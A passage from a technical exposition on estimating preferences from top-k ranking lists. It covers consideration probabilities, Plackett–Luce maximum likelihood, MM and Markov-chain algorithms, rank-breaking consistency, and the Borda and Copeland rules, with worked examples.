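We could correct the either-listed comparison if we knew what people considered. *Quantile restrictions, revealed rankings, and the limits of multinomial choice* (2026) studies a choice between two options when some people consider only one of them. Let $\gamma_A$ be the probability of considering only A, and $\gamma_B$ the probability of considering only B. If the utilities are equal, people who consider both are equally likely to choose either, so A's share is

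$$\gamma_A + \frac{1 - \gamma_A - \gamma_B}{2} = \frac{1 + \gamma_A - \gamma_B}{2}.$$

We can infer that A has the higher utility only if A's share exceeds this cut-off. The cut-off equals one half only when $\gamma_A = \gamma_B$.

Suppose A and B are the only options, people consider A 20 percent of the time and B 90 percent of the time, and we leave out anyone who considers neither. Then $\gamma_A = 0.022$, $\gamma_B = 0.783$ and the cut-off is 0.120. If A has twice the weight of B, its share is 0.152. This is far below one half but above the cut-off, so we correctly infer that A has the higher utility. A's share could never exceed $1 - \gamma_B = 0.217$, however much people liked it, because the other 78.3 percent consider only B.

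### Why the lists may not reveal what people considered

We can't always work out the consideration probabilities from the lists. Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues prove that this is true even if we know every utility and the exact probability of every list. In the simplest example, all items have equal utilities and the same consideration probability $p$. By symmetry, every top-k list is equally probable whether $p$ is 0.1 or 0.9, so no number of lists could distinguish the two values.

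The general proof uses items with extreme differences in utility. An example for top-2 lists of four items has one excellent item that everyone considers and ranks first, two good items, and one bad item that takes second place only when a person overlooks both good ones. Then the only information in the lists about consideration is how often the bad item comes second. It comes second in 10 percent of lists if people consider each good item with probability 0.5 and the bad one with probability 0.333, and also if those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.583.

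The theorem shows that, for any number of items and any list length, the consideration probabilities remain unknown for some utilities. It doesn't show this for all utilities. But if people name only their first choice, the probabilities remain unknown whatever the utilities are. With $n$ items there are $n$ unknown consideration probabilities, but only $n - 1$ of the first-choice shares can vary independently, because the shares add up to 1.

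Surveys that ask people which items they considered, or records of the products that online shoppers viewed, can help. Choices made under very different conditions can also reveal consideration. If A becomes so expensive that everyone who considers both options chooses B, only people who considered nothing else still choose A, so A's remaining share is $\gamma_A$. *Quantile restrictions, revealed rankings, and the limits of multinomial choice* notes that the limiting shares at both extremes identify $\gamma_A$ and $\gamma_B$.

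### Comparing two consideration probabilities

If we know which of two items has the higher utility, we can sometimes tell which one people consider more often. In the example, A has the higher utility but appears on far fewer lists than B. If people considered A at least as often as B, A would appear on more lists, so they must consider B more often.

Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues turn this reasoning into a numerical bound. Let $i$ have a higher utility than $j$, and let $c$ be the share of lists with $i$ in the first $l$ positions divided by the share with $j$ there. If $c \le 1$ for some $l$ up to $k$, then

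$$\frac{p_i}{1 - p_i} \le c \times \frac{p_j}{1 - p_j}.$$

Each side contains the odds of considering an item, which are the probability of considering it divided by the probability of overlooking it. The odds for $i$ are at most $c$ times the odds for $j$.

To derive the bound, we remove the lists with both items in the first $l$ positions, since they could hide a difference in consideration. These lists add equally to the two shares and $c \le 1$, so removing them can't raise the ratio. The share of lists with only $i$ in those positions is therefore at most $c$ times the share with only $j$ there.

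Some of the remaining lists come from people who considered both items. Among these people, lists with $i$ but not $j$ in the first $l$ positions are more probable than lists with $j$ but not $i$ there, because replacing $j$ with the higher-utility $i$ raises a list's probability. Removing these people's lists therefore reduces $i$'s total more than $j$'s, and the inequality still holds.

Only people who considered exactly one of the two items remain. Let $L_i$ be the probability that a person considers $i$ but not $j$ and ranks $i$ in the first $l$ positions, and define $L_j$ the same way with $i$ and $j$ swapped. So far, we have shown that $L_i \le c L_j$.

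Take any consideration set that contains $i$ but not $j$, and replace $i$ with $j$. The size of the set does not change, so the requirement of at least $k$ items has no effect. The probability of the set changes by the factor

$$R = \frac{p_j (1 - p_i)}{p_i (1 - p_j)},$$

which is the odds of considering $j$ divided by the odds of considering $i$. Against the same competitors, $j$ has a smaller chance than $i$ of reaching the first $l$ positions because its weight is lower. It follows that $L_j \le R L_i$. Combining the two inequalities gives $L_i \le cR L_i$, so $cR$ must be at least 1. Rearranging this gives the bound.

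In the example, replacing A with B changes the set "A, C, D", which has probability 0.02, into "B, C, D", which has probability 0.72. The factor $R$ is 36, which equals B's odds of 9 divided by A's odds of 0.25.

Suppose we know that $p_B = 0.9$ but don't know $p_A$. A appears on 16.4 percent of the top-2 lists and B on 70.3 percent, so $c = 0.234$. The odds of considering A are at most 0.234 × 9 = 2.10, so $p_A$ is at most 2.10/3.10, or about 0.68. Using only first places gives a slightly weaker limit of 0.70. If we instead know that $p_A = 0.2$ but don't know $p_B$, then $p_B$ must be at least 0.52.

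The limit of 0.68 is far above the true value of 0.2. We can improve it by starting the derivation one step later, with lists that name only one of the two items. Lists naming only A make up 8.9 percent of the total and lists naming only B 62.8 percent, a ratio of 0.142. Using this ratio in place of $c$ lowers the limit to 0.56.

All these calculations need a value for $p_A$ or $p_B$. Without one, we know that people consider A less often than B, but $p_A$ could still be close to 1 if $p_B$ is even closer.

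### Upper and lower limits for a single item

The lists can provide a starting value if people consider enough items on average. Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues assume that the average number of considered items is at least $\alpha k$ for some $\alpha > 1$, counting people who considered too few to make a list. They then derive limits using the quantity

$$q = (\alpha e^{1 - \alpha})^k,$$

which is an upper bound on the probability that a person considers $k$ items or fewer.

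The lower limit starts from the fact that people can't list an item without considering it. If everyone produced a list, $p_i$ would have to be at least the share of lists that name $i$. But people who considered fewer than $k$ items are missing from the data, and they may have overlooked $i$ more often. Allowing for them gives

$$p_i \ge P(i \text{ listed}) \times (1 - q).$$

The upper limit on the consideration probability $p_i$ comes from how often $i$ is ranked first. If people always considered every other item, $i$ would come first with probability $p_i w_i / W$, where $W$ is the total weight. People sometimes overlook other items, which should make $i$ come first more often than this. An item that has a high utility but seldom comes first must therefore have a low consideration probability.

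This reasoning can fail when people consider exactly $k$ items. Suppose we ask for top-2 lists from two equally good items, G and H, and a hopeless one. People always consider G but consider H only 2 percent of the time. If nobody considers the hopeless item, only people who consider both G and H can make a list, and G comes first half the time. If everyone considers the hopeless item, everyone can make a list, and G comes first 99 percent of the time. The extra competitor raises G's share of first places because the data now include people who don't consider H.

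An additional term covers such cases, and the upper limit is

$$p_i \le \frac{W}{w_i} \left( P(i \text{ first}) + \frac{kq}{1 - q} \right).$$

In the running example, we don't need the corrections if we know that everyone considers C and D. Nobody is then missing from the data, so A's appearance on 16.4 percent of the lists means that $p_A$ is at least 0.164. If everyone considered B too, A would come first with probability $p_A \times 4/8$. Overlooking B can only raise that probability, and A comes first in 10.3 percent of the lists, so $p_A$ is at most 0.207. The two limits are close together, and the true value of 0.2 lies between them.

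The general formulas perform much worse here because they use only the average number of items people consider, which is 3.1. The lower limit for A falls to 0.03, and the upper limit is above 1, so it is useless. The method works better when people consider many more items than they list.

Limits for one item can also improve the limits for another. Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues draw an arrow from one item to another if the first has the higher utility but the second appears more often in the first $l$ positions for some $l$. They can apply the bound on the odds to any pair joined by an arrow. A lower limit for the item at the start of the arrow may then raise the lower limit for the item at its end, and an upper limit for the item at the end may reduce the upper limit for the item at the start. Every arrow points to an item with lower utility, so the arrows can't form a cycle, and one pass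 through the items in order is enough for each kind of limit.

### The state-history survey

Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues applied these methods to the state-history survey, which had about 2,900 participants. In the Top-3 task, people had to recall the three states they named. The Random-10 task listed all ten states they had to rate, so nobody could forget one.

The researchers estimated the utilities by fitting an ordinary Plackett–Luce model to the Random-10 rankings, and assumed the same utilities applied in the Top-3 task. The both-listed comparison was too noisy for states that rarely appeared on the Top-3 lists. It would also have given only the order of the utilities, but the upper limits depend on each state's share of the total weight.

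They found many pairs in which the state with the higher estimated utility appeared less often near the top of the lists. They concluded from these pairs that people were more likely to consider Massachusetts than Virginia, and Virginia than New York or Pennsylvania.

To calculate limits for individual states, they set $\alpha = 5$, which assumes that people considered at least 15 states on average. Massachusetts and Virginia had the highest intervals, with consideration probabilities between 0.59 and 1. Missouri had the lowest upper limit, at 0.11, so under these assumptions at least 89 percent of people didn't consider it when choosing their three states. Most states had upper limits below 0.3 or 0.4.

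Five of the eight states with the highest lower limits were among the thirteen original colonies: Massachusetts, Virginia, New York, Pennsylvania and Delaware. California and Texas, the two most populous states, were also in this group. The eighth was Washington, perhaps because some people confused it with Washington, D.C.

The Top-3 lists don't show how many states people considered, so the average of 15 is an assumption. It has little effect on the lower limits but a large effect on the upper ones. The table shows what the two formulas give for other averages. The last column shows how much the additional term adds to the upper limit of a state with one fiftieth of the total weight.

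| Average number of states considered | Lower limit multiplied by | Added to the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.602 | 99 |
| 9 | 0.933 | 10.8 |
| 12 | 0.992 | 1.19 |
| 15 | 0.999 | 0.12 |

If we assume an average of 12 states instead of 15, the formula alone gives an upper limit of 1 or more for such a state, which is no use because no probability exceeds 1. The formula is conservative, so the true probabilities could still be low, but we could no longer show this with the method unless we also used another state's limit.

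The theorems use exact list probabilities and utilities, so sampling error also affects the results. Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues suggest using confidence intervals for the shares of lists and applying the bound on the odds only to pairs with a statistically significant reversal between utility and appearance.

The survey also gives a reason to doubt that consideration is unrelated to personal taste. The psychologists' paper, *Collective Narcissism* (2018), reports that residents' average estimates of their home state's share of US history added up to 907 percent across the fifty states, and gives selective memory as one explanation for the overestimates. Virginians credited their state with 41 percent, while people from elsewhere gave it 24 percent, according to WashU's *Sorry Virginia, U.S. history isn’t all about you*.

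People from Kansas, for example, probably think of Kansas more readily than other people do and rate it more highly. If they wrote most of the few lists that name Kansas, it could rank above states with higher utilities when we compare each pair of states using only the lists that name both.

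## Estimating utility differences from top-k lists

If people consider every item, top-k lists can show which of two items has the higher utility and by how much. The standard estimation method is *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the utilities that make the observed lists most probable.

### The log-likelihood

The probability of several independent lists is the product of their separate probabilities, and each of those is a product over picks. Taking logarithms turns everything into a sum. For $N$ lists, let $r_{ls}$ be the item in position $s$ of list $l$, and $D_{ls}$ the remaining weight just before that pick. The log-likelihood is

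$$\ell(u) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} \sum_{s=1}^{k} \left[ u_{r_{ls}} - \ln D_{ls} \right].$$

This function is concave in the utilities, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. Suppose each utility $u_i$ changes at a constant rate $v_i$. The terms $u_{r_{ls}}$ are then linear, so their second derivatives are zero. The second derivative of $\ln D_{ls}$ is the variance of $v_i$ when we draw $i$ from the available items with probability $w_i/D_{ls}$. A variance can't be negative, so $-\ln D_{ls}$ is concave.

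Every item is available at the first pick, so the variance there is zero only if all the utilities change at the same rate. Such a change leaves every gap the same, so at most one set of gaps can maximise the log-likelihood. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, proves concavity differently, for rankings that may cover different sets of items. For such rankings, the maximum can be unique only if the items cannot be split into two groups that are never compared with each other.

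The slope of the log-likelihood compares two counts:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_i} = (\text{lists naming } i) - \sum_{\text{picks with } i \text{ available}} \frac{w_i}{D}.$$

The first is the number of times people picked $i$, and the second is the expected number under the model, given which items were available at each pick. Han and Xu derive the same equation and show that the two counts must be equal at the maximum.

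We can check this on the 168 top-2 lists from the running example, which occur in exact proportion to their probabilities under weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1.

| Item | Lists naming it | Expected with equal weights | Expected with weights 4, 2, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 136 | 70 | 136 |
| B | 96 | 84 | 96 |
| C | 52 | 91 | 52 |
| D | 52 | 91 | 52 |

With equal weights, the expected number of picks is far too low for A and too high for C and D, so raising A's utility and lowering theirs makes the lists more probable. With the true weights, all the expected counts agree with the observed counts.

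If people name only their first choice, solving the equations gives each item a weight proportional to its share of first choices. For longer lists, we need to solve the equations numerically.

### When the estimates are infinite

If nobody lists an item, lowering its utility always makes the data more probable, so its estimate goes to minus infinity. Hunter's general condition for finite estimates is that, for every split of the items into two groups, each group contains an item that ranks above some item in the other group at least once.

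For top-k lists from one shared pool, this condition holds exactly when every item appears on at least one list and no group of $m < k$ items fills the top $m$ places of every list. For example, if the same item comes first on every top-3 list, its estimated utility is infinite.

Rare items often fail the first check. In the earlier example with ninety-six items, 185 top-2 lists were enough to order A and B by the either-listed comparison, but we would expect about two of the other ninety-four items to appear on none of them. The estimated gap between A and B would still be finite, because an item with an estimated weight of zero drops out of the denominators.

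One remedy is to remove such items. Hunter fitted the model to the 2002 NASCAR season after removing four drivers who came last in every race they entered. Instead of removing items, the R package that Turner and colleagues describe adds an imaginary item and gives every real item half a win and half a loss against it. This makes all the estimates finite but also moves them closer together. The effect is small with many rankings, but it changed the estimates considerably in an example with only five.

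### Hunter's algorithm, step by step

Hunter's algorithm finds the maximum by repeatedly correcting the weights:

1. Start with any positive weights, such as 1 for every item.
2. Work out the remaining weight $D$ at every pick on every list.
3. For each item, divide the number of lists naming it by the sum of $1/D$ over all the picks at which it was available. The result is its new weight.
4. Return to step 2 and repeat until the weights stop changing.

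Hunter wrote the formula for complete rankings of subsets. For top-k lists, the sum stops after $k$ picks and $D$ includes the unlisted items. Step 3 is equivalent to multiplying each old weight by the ratio of observed to expected picks. If all weights start at 1, A's rises to 136/70 = 1.94 and B's to 96/84 = 1.14, while C's and D's each fall to 52/91 = 0.57.

The next table rescales the weights after every pass so that C and D have weight 1.

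| Pass | A's weight | B's weight | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.40 | 2.00 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 3.87 | 2.01 | 0.654 |
| 3 | 3.97 | 2.00 | 0.684 |
| 4 | 3.99 | 2.00 | 0.691 |
| Limit | 4 | 2 | 0.693 |

MM stands for minorization–maximization. The difficult part of the log-likelihood is $-\ln D$, which mixes the weights of many items. It is a convex function of $D$, so its tangent line at the current value of $D$ lies below it everywhere else. Hunter replaces each $-\ln D$ with this tangent line. The new function has a separate term for each item, and step 3 gives its exact maximum. Because the new function equals the log-likelihood at the current weights and is never above it, any step from those weights that raises the new function also raises the log-likelihood.

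On the NASCAR data, with 83 drivers and 36 races, the MM algorithm converged in 26 passes and about 0.22 million arithmetic operations. Hunter compared it with Newton–Raphson, a general method that also uses second derivatives. Newton–Raphson took 10 passes but 14.45 million operations. In 4 of those passes, the Newton–Raphson step would have lowered the likelihood, so Hunter substituted an MM step. Hunter notes that MM algorithms often need several hundred passes, so 26 was unusually few.

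Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou (2020) prove in *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models* that the algorithm can converge arbitrarily slowly as the prior gets flatter. *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (2019) extends the convergence analysis to the Plackett–Luce model.

### Weights from a Markov chain

Lucas Maystre and Matthias Grossglauser proposed a different algorithm in 2015, which *Spectral Survival Analysis* (2025) restates. In this algorithm, a token jumps at random between items. It jumps from $j$ to $i$ at a rate equal to the sum of $1/D$ over all picks where someone chose $i$ while $j$ was available, so it tends to move towards items that people prefer. The long-run share of time it spends on each item is that item's estimated weight.

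This works because the likelihood is highest when each item's observed picks equal its expected picks, and the token then arrives at each item as often as it leaves. The rates depend on the weights we want to find, through $D$, so we can start with equal weights, find the long-run shares, use those to recalculate the rates, and repeat.

In the first pass over the 168 lists, $D$ is 4 at the first pick and 3 at the second. People pick A first 84 times and pick it second, with B still available, 24 times. The rate from B to A is therefore 84/4 + 24/3 = 29. The rate from A to B is 42/4 + 12/3 = 14.5. For the flows to balance, the token must spend twice as long on A as on B, which is the correct ratio of weights. The other pairs also have the correct ratios, so a single pass recovers the weights 4, 2, 1 and 1 exactly, whereas Hunter's algorithm was still slightly off after four passes.

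The first pass can start from the wrong weights and still recover the right ratio, because people pick A and B in the ratio 2 to 1 whenever both are available, and dividing both counts by the same $D$ doesn't change that ratio. In a real sample the counts are noisy, and the choice of $D$ affects how well the noise averages out. Turner and colleagues describe the result of one pass as a close approximation to the maximum likelihood estimate, which further passes reach.

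*Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons* (2023) also develops a spectral estimator, for rankings of several items at a time. According to Han and Xu, it allows some items to appear in many more comparisons than others.

### Which pairwise comparisons give the right gap

After rank breaking, we can fit a logit model to the pairwise comparisons as if they were independent. With only two items, the estimated utility difference is the logarithm of the ratio of their wins against each other. For A and B, we get three different estimates from the 168 lists, depending on which comparisons we keep.

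| Lists kept | A above B | B above A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming both | 42 | 28 | ln 1.5 = 0.405 |
| Naming only one | 66 | 26 | ln 2.54 = 0.932 |
| Naming at least one | 108 | 54 | ln 2 = 0.693 |

Only the last estimate matches the true gap. More data would not correct the other two, because the lists are already in exact proportion to their probabilities. In the pool of ninety-six items, using only lists that name both items would give an estimate of ln(98/96), or 0.021, when the true gap is still 0.693.

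An estimator is *consistent* if it converges to the true value as the number of rankings grows. For consistency under the Plackett–Luce model, the theorem that Hossein Azari Soufiani and colleagues developed in 2013 and 2014 requires us to compare a listed item with either everything below it or nothing below it. Khetan and Oh explain that all comparisons from one pick must also have the same weight, though different picks can have different weights.

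| Comparisons from a top-3 list | Consistent? |
|---|---|
| First item against all the others | Yes |
| Each listed item against everything below it | Yes |
| The same, with the second pick counted double | Yes |
| Listed items against each other only | No |
| Each listed item against the next one only | No |
| Listed items against unlisted ones only | No |

At each pick, the odds of picking one available item over another equal the ratio of their weights, provided that we decide which comparisons to use before we know the later picks. If we count "A above B" only when B also makes the list, whether A's win counts depends on later picks.

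Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, let the researcher weight pairs of items as well as positions, for instance by counting every comparison of A and B twice. They prove that the estimator is consistent if and only if the position weights follow the rule above, each pair has the same weight whichever item wins, and the pairs with positive weight connect all the items.

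"Full" rank breaking, which uses every comparison we can read off the data, is consistent for top-k lists, where we know the pick at which each listed item was chosen. Khetan and Oh report that full breaking is inconsistent, but their result concerns more general data. Suppose someone names only the item in fourth place and says which three are above it, without ordering them. Full breaking would then compare each of the top three with each item below fourth place, although we don't know at which pick each of the three was chosen.

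The rule also depends on Gumbel noise. For normal noise, Zhao and Xia prove that the only consistent breaking gives equal weight to every pair of positions in a complete ranking. A top-k list that omits two or more items doesn't rank those items against each other, so pairwise fitting of such lists is inconsistent under normal noise, even if we use every comparison they contain.

Researchers can also break the rule by accident through their choice of software. When Turner and colleagues reviewed the available programs in 2019, their own package and the Python package choix accepted only complete rankings of subsets. Such a program treats the top-2 list "A, B" as a ranking of A and B alone and ignores C and D. With the 168 lists, it would report a gap of 0.405. The packages PLMIX, ROlogit and mixedMem used the correct formula for top-k lists.

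Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, calculate probabilities for top-2 lists and rankings of a subset, using an example with four restaurants. If the restaurants have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the top-2 list with the 0.4 restaurant first and the 0.3 restaurant second has probability 0.4 × 0.3/0.6 = 0.2. If only those two restaurants are ranked, the same order has probability 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57.

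### How precise the consistent methods are

The consistent methods all converge to the same gap, but some need more lists than others. For top-2 lists from the running example, large-sample theory gives the number of lists each method needs to estimate the gap between A and B with a standard error of 0.1.

| Method | Lists needed |
|---|---|
| Full likelihood | 377 |
| Rank breaking, all comparisons weighted equally | 380 |
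| Generalized method of moments | 389 |
| Either-listed comparison of A and B alone | 467 |
| Likelihood of first choices only | 600 |

The *generalized method of moments* in the third row is Azari Soufiani and colleagues' estimator from 2013. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of lists that put $i$ above $j$, counting listed items as above unlisted ones. Under the model, $n_{ij}$ and $n_{ji}$ are on average in the ratio $w_i$ to $w_j$, so $n_{ij}w_j$ and $n_{ji}w_i$ should be about equal. The estimator chooses weights that satisfy

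$$\sum_{j \ne i} \left( n_{ij} w_j - n_{ji} w_i \right) = 0$$

for every item $i$. These equations are linear in the weights, so a computer can solve them in one step.

The either-listed comparison needs more lists because it does not use indirect evidence. If A beats C by more than B does, that suggests A's utility is higher than B's, and the first three methods use this information. Indirect evidence adds little when the pool is large and the lists are short. With ninety-six items, using the full likelihood instead of the either-listed comparison reduces the number of top-2 lists needed by less than 2 percent.

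Rank breaking loses almost no precision here, but its usual standard errors are wrong. Each top-2 list of four items produces five comparisons from only two picks, so the comparisons are not independent. A standard logit program treats them as independent and would report a standard error for the gap between A and B that is about 16 percent too small.

Precision also depends on which items we compare. With the full likelihood, estimating the gap between C and D to the same standard error requires 652 lists, compared with 377 for A and B, because people list C and D less often. In simulations with 1,024 items, Khetan and Oh also found much larger errors for items with low utility when people ranked only their top choices.

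#### Simulations

In Khetan and Oh's main comparison, each simulated person saw 128 of the 1,024 items and ranked the top few. Khetan and Oh weighted the comparisons from each pick by one over the number of items still below it, so every pick had the same total weight. The errors were indistinguishable from those of the full likelihood. Weighting all comparisons equally gave somewhat larger errors. The method of moments was even less precise, but about four times faster than Khetan and Oh's algorithm.

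They also used data that ranked only some positions to test an inconsistent method based on randomly chosen comparisons. With small samples, its error was sometimes smaller than the consistent method's because its estimates varied less. As the sample grew, the consistent method's error kept shrinking, while the inconsistent method's bias remained. Performance on a few hundred rankings is therefore a poor guide to whether a method is consistent.

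Zhao and Xia (2018) compared three methods on complete rankings of ten items, averaging over 50,000 trials. With many rankings, two passes of Maystre and Grossglauser's algorithm gave the most precise estimates, followed by Zhao and Xia's composite likelihood and then Khetan and Oh's rank breaking. The order for speed was the reverse. Composite likelihood was more precise than ordinary rank breaking because it gave more weight to pairs with similar estimated utilities.

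Han and Xu simulated 1,000 items and about 39,800 rankings of three to six items. They fitted the model to the full rankings, to only the first one or two places, and to all the pairwise comparisons.

| Data used | Average standard deviation of a utility | Seconds to compute the standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Full rankings | 0.105 | 284 |
| All pairwise comparisons | 0.112 | 5.5 |
| First two places | 0.135 | 11 |
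| First place only | 0.187 | 3.8 |

Since the variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data, the pairwise method would need about 14 percent more rankings to match the full likelihood. Using only first places would take more than three times as many. In separate simulations, the pairwise method's largest error over all items was smaller than the full likelihood's in about one run in five, so the difference is easy to miss in a single dataset.

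#### Error rates as the number of items grows

With a fixed pool of items, the errors of all the consistent methods shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Guaranteeing accuracy is harder when the number of items also grows, because there are more utilities to estimate.

Khetan and Oh prove that with $M$ items and a total of $T$ picks across all the top-k lists, the typical error of their method is at most of order $\sqrt{M \ln M / T}$. This holds if the utilities lie in a fixed range and the sets people see connect the items well. No unbiased estimator can improve on order $\sqrt{M/T}$ in the worst case, so such an estimator could beat their bound by at most a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln M}$.

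Even when the typical error is small, the error for a few items could be large. Han and Xu show that if each item is in about $m$ rankings, the largest error over all items is at most of order $\sqrt{(\ln M)^3 / m}$, both for the likelihood methods and for pairwise fitting. Their theorem assumes that the number of items each person sees stays bounded as the total number of items grows, so it applies to studies that give each person a small set but not to a survey where everyone chooses from one growing pool.

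Han and Xu also prove that each item's estimate is approximately normal, which justifies the usual confidence intervals, but only if no items appear in vastly more rankings than others. In a simulation with 300 items, the 95 percent intervals for a group of 30 contained the true utility less and less often as they added more rankings within that group.

### Computing cost

The exact likelihood of a top-k list needs only one fraction per pick, so it doesn't require the sum over orders that rank breaking was designed to avoid. Rank breaking helps mainly with data such as "this item is fourth", where the exact likelihood has to add up every possible order of the three items above, and the number of orders grows factorially with the position. For 10,000 top-3 lists of fifty states, the exact likelihood has 30,000 fractions, while rank breaking produces 1.44 million comparisons, although a computer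 can store those as win counts for 1,225 pairs.

The long computing time for full rankings in Han and Xu's table is for the standard deviations, not the estimates. Their formula for the standard deviations averages over every possible order of the items in a ranking. In their data on 6,328 Hong Kong horse races, some races had 14 runners, which can finish in about 87 billion orders, so they used the pairwise method there. Hunter instead calculated standard errors from the second derivatives of the log-likelihood at the observed rankings. This avoids going through every order but requires inverting a matrix with about as many rows as there are items.

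The implementation can affect speed more than the choice of algorithm does. Turner and colleagues timed three R packages on 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi. All three use the MM algorithm, but PLMIX took 0.1 seconds, PlackettLuce 1.4 and StatRank 23.

Researchers can also estimate utility differences with software for survival analysis, which medical statisticians use to study how long patients live. In the race description of the Plackett–Luce model, a top-k list records the order of the first $k$ arrivals, as a medical study might record the order of the first $k$ deaths. The Cox proportional hazards model, a standard survival analysis method, has the same likelihood as the Plackett–Luce model. Turner and colleagues note that the rank-ordered logit commands in Stata and R use this equivalence but become slow with many items or many different rankings.

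### Rankings inferred from purchases

*Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (Chen, Fuh and Tsai, 2026) applies pairwise fitting to an online wine retailer's sales records, which contain no explicit rankings. If a customer has bought one category of wine and not another, the paper counts this as a preference for the first. Each customer's utility for a wine depends on its region, grape and price, and on hidden features that the model learns from customers with similar purchases.

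Popular wines appear in more comparisons than obscure ones, so Chen and colleagues estimate how likely each wine is to enter a comparison. They then weight each pair of wines by one over the product of their probabilities. With these weights, the method recommends wines better than a benchmark based on popularity, especially wines the customer has not bought before.

It is less clear that the method measures utility gaps correctly. If a customer's purchases were the top $k$ items of a Plackett–Luce ranking, the method would compare listed items only with unlisted ones, which is one of the inconsistent breakings. In the running example, this breaking estimates the gap between A and B as 0.932 instead of 0.693. The weights can't correct this error, because they multiply A's 66 wins and B's 26 by the same number. For the same reason, they can't undo the losses of a wine that a customer never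 noticed.

The weights do affect how much each pair contributes when one set of utilities has to fit many pairs. This matters in Chen and colleagues' model, where wines from the same region share part of their utility. Without the weights, a region's estimated value would depend mostly on its best-known wines.

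## Estimators that use only the order of items

The likelihood methods assume Gumbel noise to estimate how far apart the utilities are. A researcher who wants only the order of the utilities can use simpler rules, some of which also work under many other noise distributions.

### Average position and pairwise majorities

The *Borda* rule sorts items by their average position. The *Copeland* rule sorts them by the number of other items that each one beats in a majority of rankings. We can calculate both from pairwise shares. If $\hat p_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons that put $i$ above $j$, then

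$$\text{Borda}_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \hat p_{ij}, \qquad \text{Copeland}_i = \text{number of items } j \text{ with } \hat p_{ij} > \tfrac12.$$

In complete rankings of $M$ items, an item's average position is $M$ minus its Borda score, so sorting by either gives the same order.

The Copeland and Borda rules can produce different rankings. Suppose three people rank X, Y, Z and two people rank Y, Z, X. X beats each other item by 3 to 2, so it ranks first under Copeland. Y ranks first under Borda because its average position is 1.6, while X's is 1.8 because the two people who prefer Y to X put X last.

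Copeland ranks the items in order of utility whenever the majority in every pair, however small, favours the item with the higher utility. The best item then beats all the others, the second best beats all but one, and so on.

Borda also depends on the sizes, but it finds the right order under strong stochastic transitivity. Complete rankings from a Plackett–Luce model have this property, so both rules find the right order given enough rankings.

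Borda can need fewer rankings than a majority vote between A and B, because it also uses how A and B compare with the other items. In the running example with four items, the normal approximation we used earlier gives 21.6 complete rankings for the majority to have about a 5 percent risk of ordering A and B wrongly, and 17.5 for Borda, which compares their average positions, to have the same risk.

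*Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves guarantees for a counting rule without assuming a Plackett–Luce model or any form of stochastic transitivity. It calls the rule "Copeland counting", but the rule counts every individual comparison an item wins, so it is closer to Borda as defined here. The rule recovers the order of the items' average chances of winning. Without strong transitivity, this order may differ from the order of the utilities.

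In a finite sample, items with equal utilities almost never have equal shares. *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods for the partial label ranking* (2025) describes versions of both rules that allow ties. The Copeland version gives each item half a win if their shares are within a margin $\beta$ of one half. The Borda version ties two items if their total scores differ by at most $\beta$. Ties under the Borda version are not always transitive. With scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 and $\beta = 0.1$, the middle item ties with both of the others, but they don't tie with each other.

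For top-k lists, we can give every unlisted item the average of the unfilled positions, which is 3.5 in top-2 lists of four items. The average positions in the running example are then 1.79 for A, 2.39 for B and 2.91 for both C and D, which is the right order. The order is always right if people consider every item, because the item with the higher utility is then more likely to be in the first $l$ positions for every $l$ up to $k$.

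If people overlook some items, this version of Borda can fail for the same reason as the either-listed comparison. Copeland still works if we compare each pair using only the lists that name both items, provided that people's tastes don't affect which items they consider. But it needs enough of these lists for every pair.

### When we see only two positions of each ranking

*Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* studies how well such rules work when most of each ranking is missing. In its model, a person makes a complete Plackett–Luce ranking, and a random process then picks two positions without regard to which items are in them. The researcher learns only which two items are in those positions and which one is ranked higher. The paper calls this *rank-dependent coarsening*.

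If the process always picks the first two positions, the data are top-2 lists in which we ignore the unlisted items. With weights of 14, 5 and 1, the heaviest item ranks above the lightest in 76 percent of the lists that contain both, compared with 93 percent of complete rankings. If the process picks two of the first $k$ positions at random, each item in a pair ranks above the other as often as it does in top-$k$ lists that contain both. If it picks from all the positions with equal probability, the shares are the same as in complete rankings.

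The paper proves that under the Plackett–Luce model, every observed majority points to the item with the higher utility, whichever positions the process favours. The proof again swaps two items and compares the probabilities. This result can fail under other models.

The paper compares fifteen methods, counting variants, that turn pairwise results into an order.

| Type of method | How it orders the items | Proved to find the true order in the limit |
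|---|---|---|
| Copeland | By majorities won | Yes |
| Feedback arc set | Chooses the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons | Yes |
| Borda | By total share of wins | No |
| Bradley–Terry likelihood | By fitted weights | No |
| Least squares | By utilities fitted to the log odds | No |
| Markov chains | By how long a token stays on each item | No |
| Pairwise coupling | By scores from methods that combine two-way classifiers | No |

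Both proofs follow from the result about majorities. With enough data, every observed majority is right with high probability. When they are all right, Copeland's method returns the true order, and any other order contradicts more comparisons than the true one.

#### A case where Borda fails

Based on its experiments, the paper conjectures that most of the other methods also find the true order in the limit. This isn't true of Borda in general. Suppose A has weight 2, B has weight 1, and twenty other items each have weight 0.001. We see the first and second positions in 96 percent of cases, and the second and third in the other 4 percent. The table shows how often A and B each beat a given light item.

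| Positions observed | A beats the light item | B beats the light item |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.747 | 0.599 |
| Second and third | 0.990 | 0.981 |
| All comparisons together | 0.855 | 0.918 |

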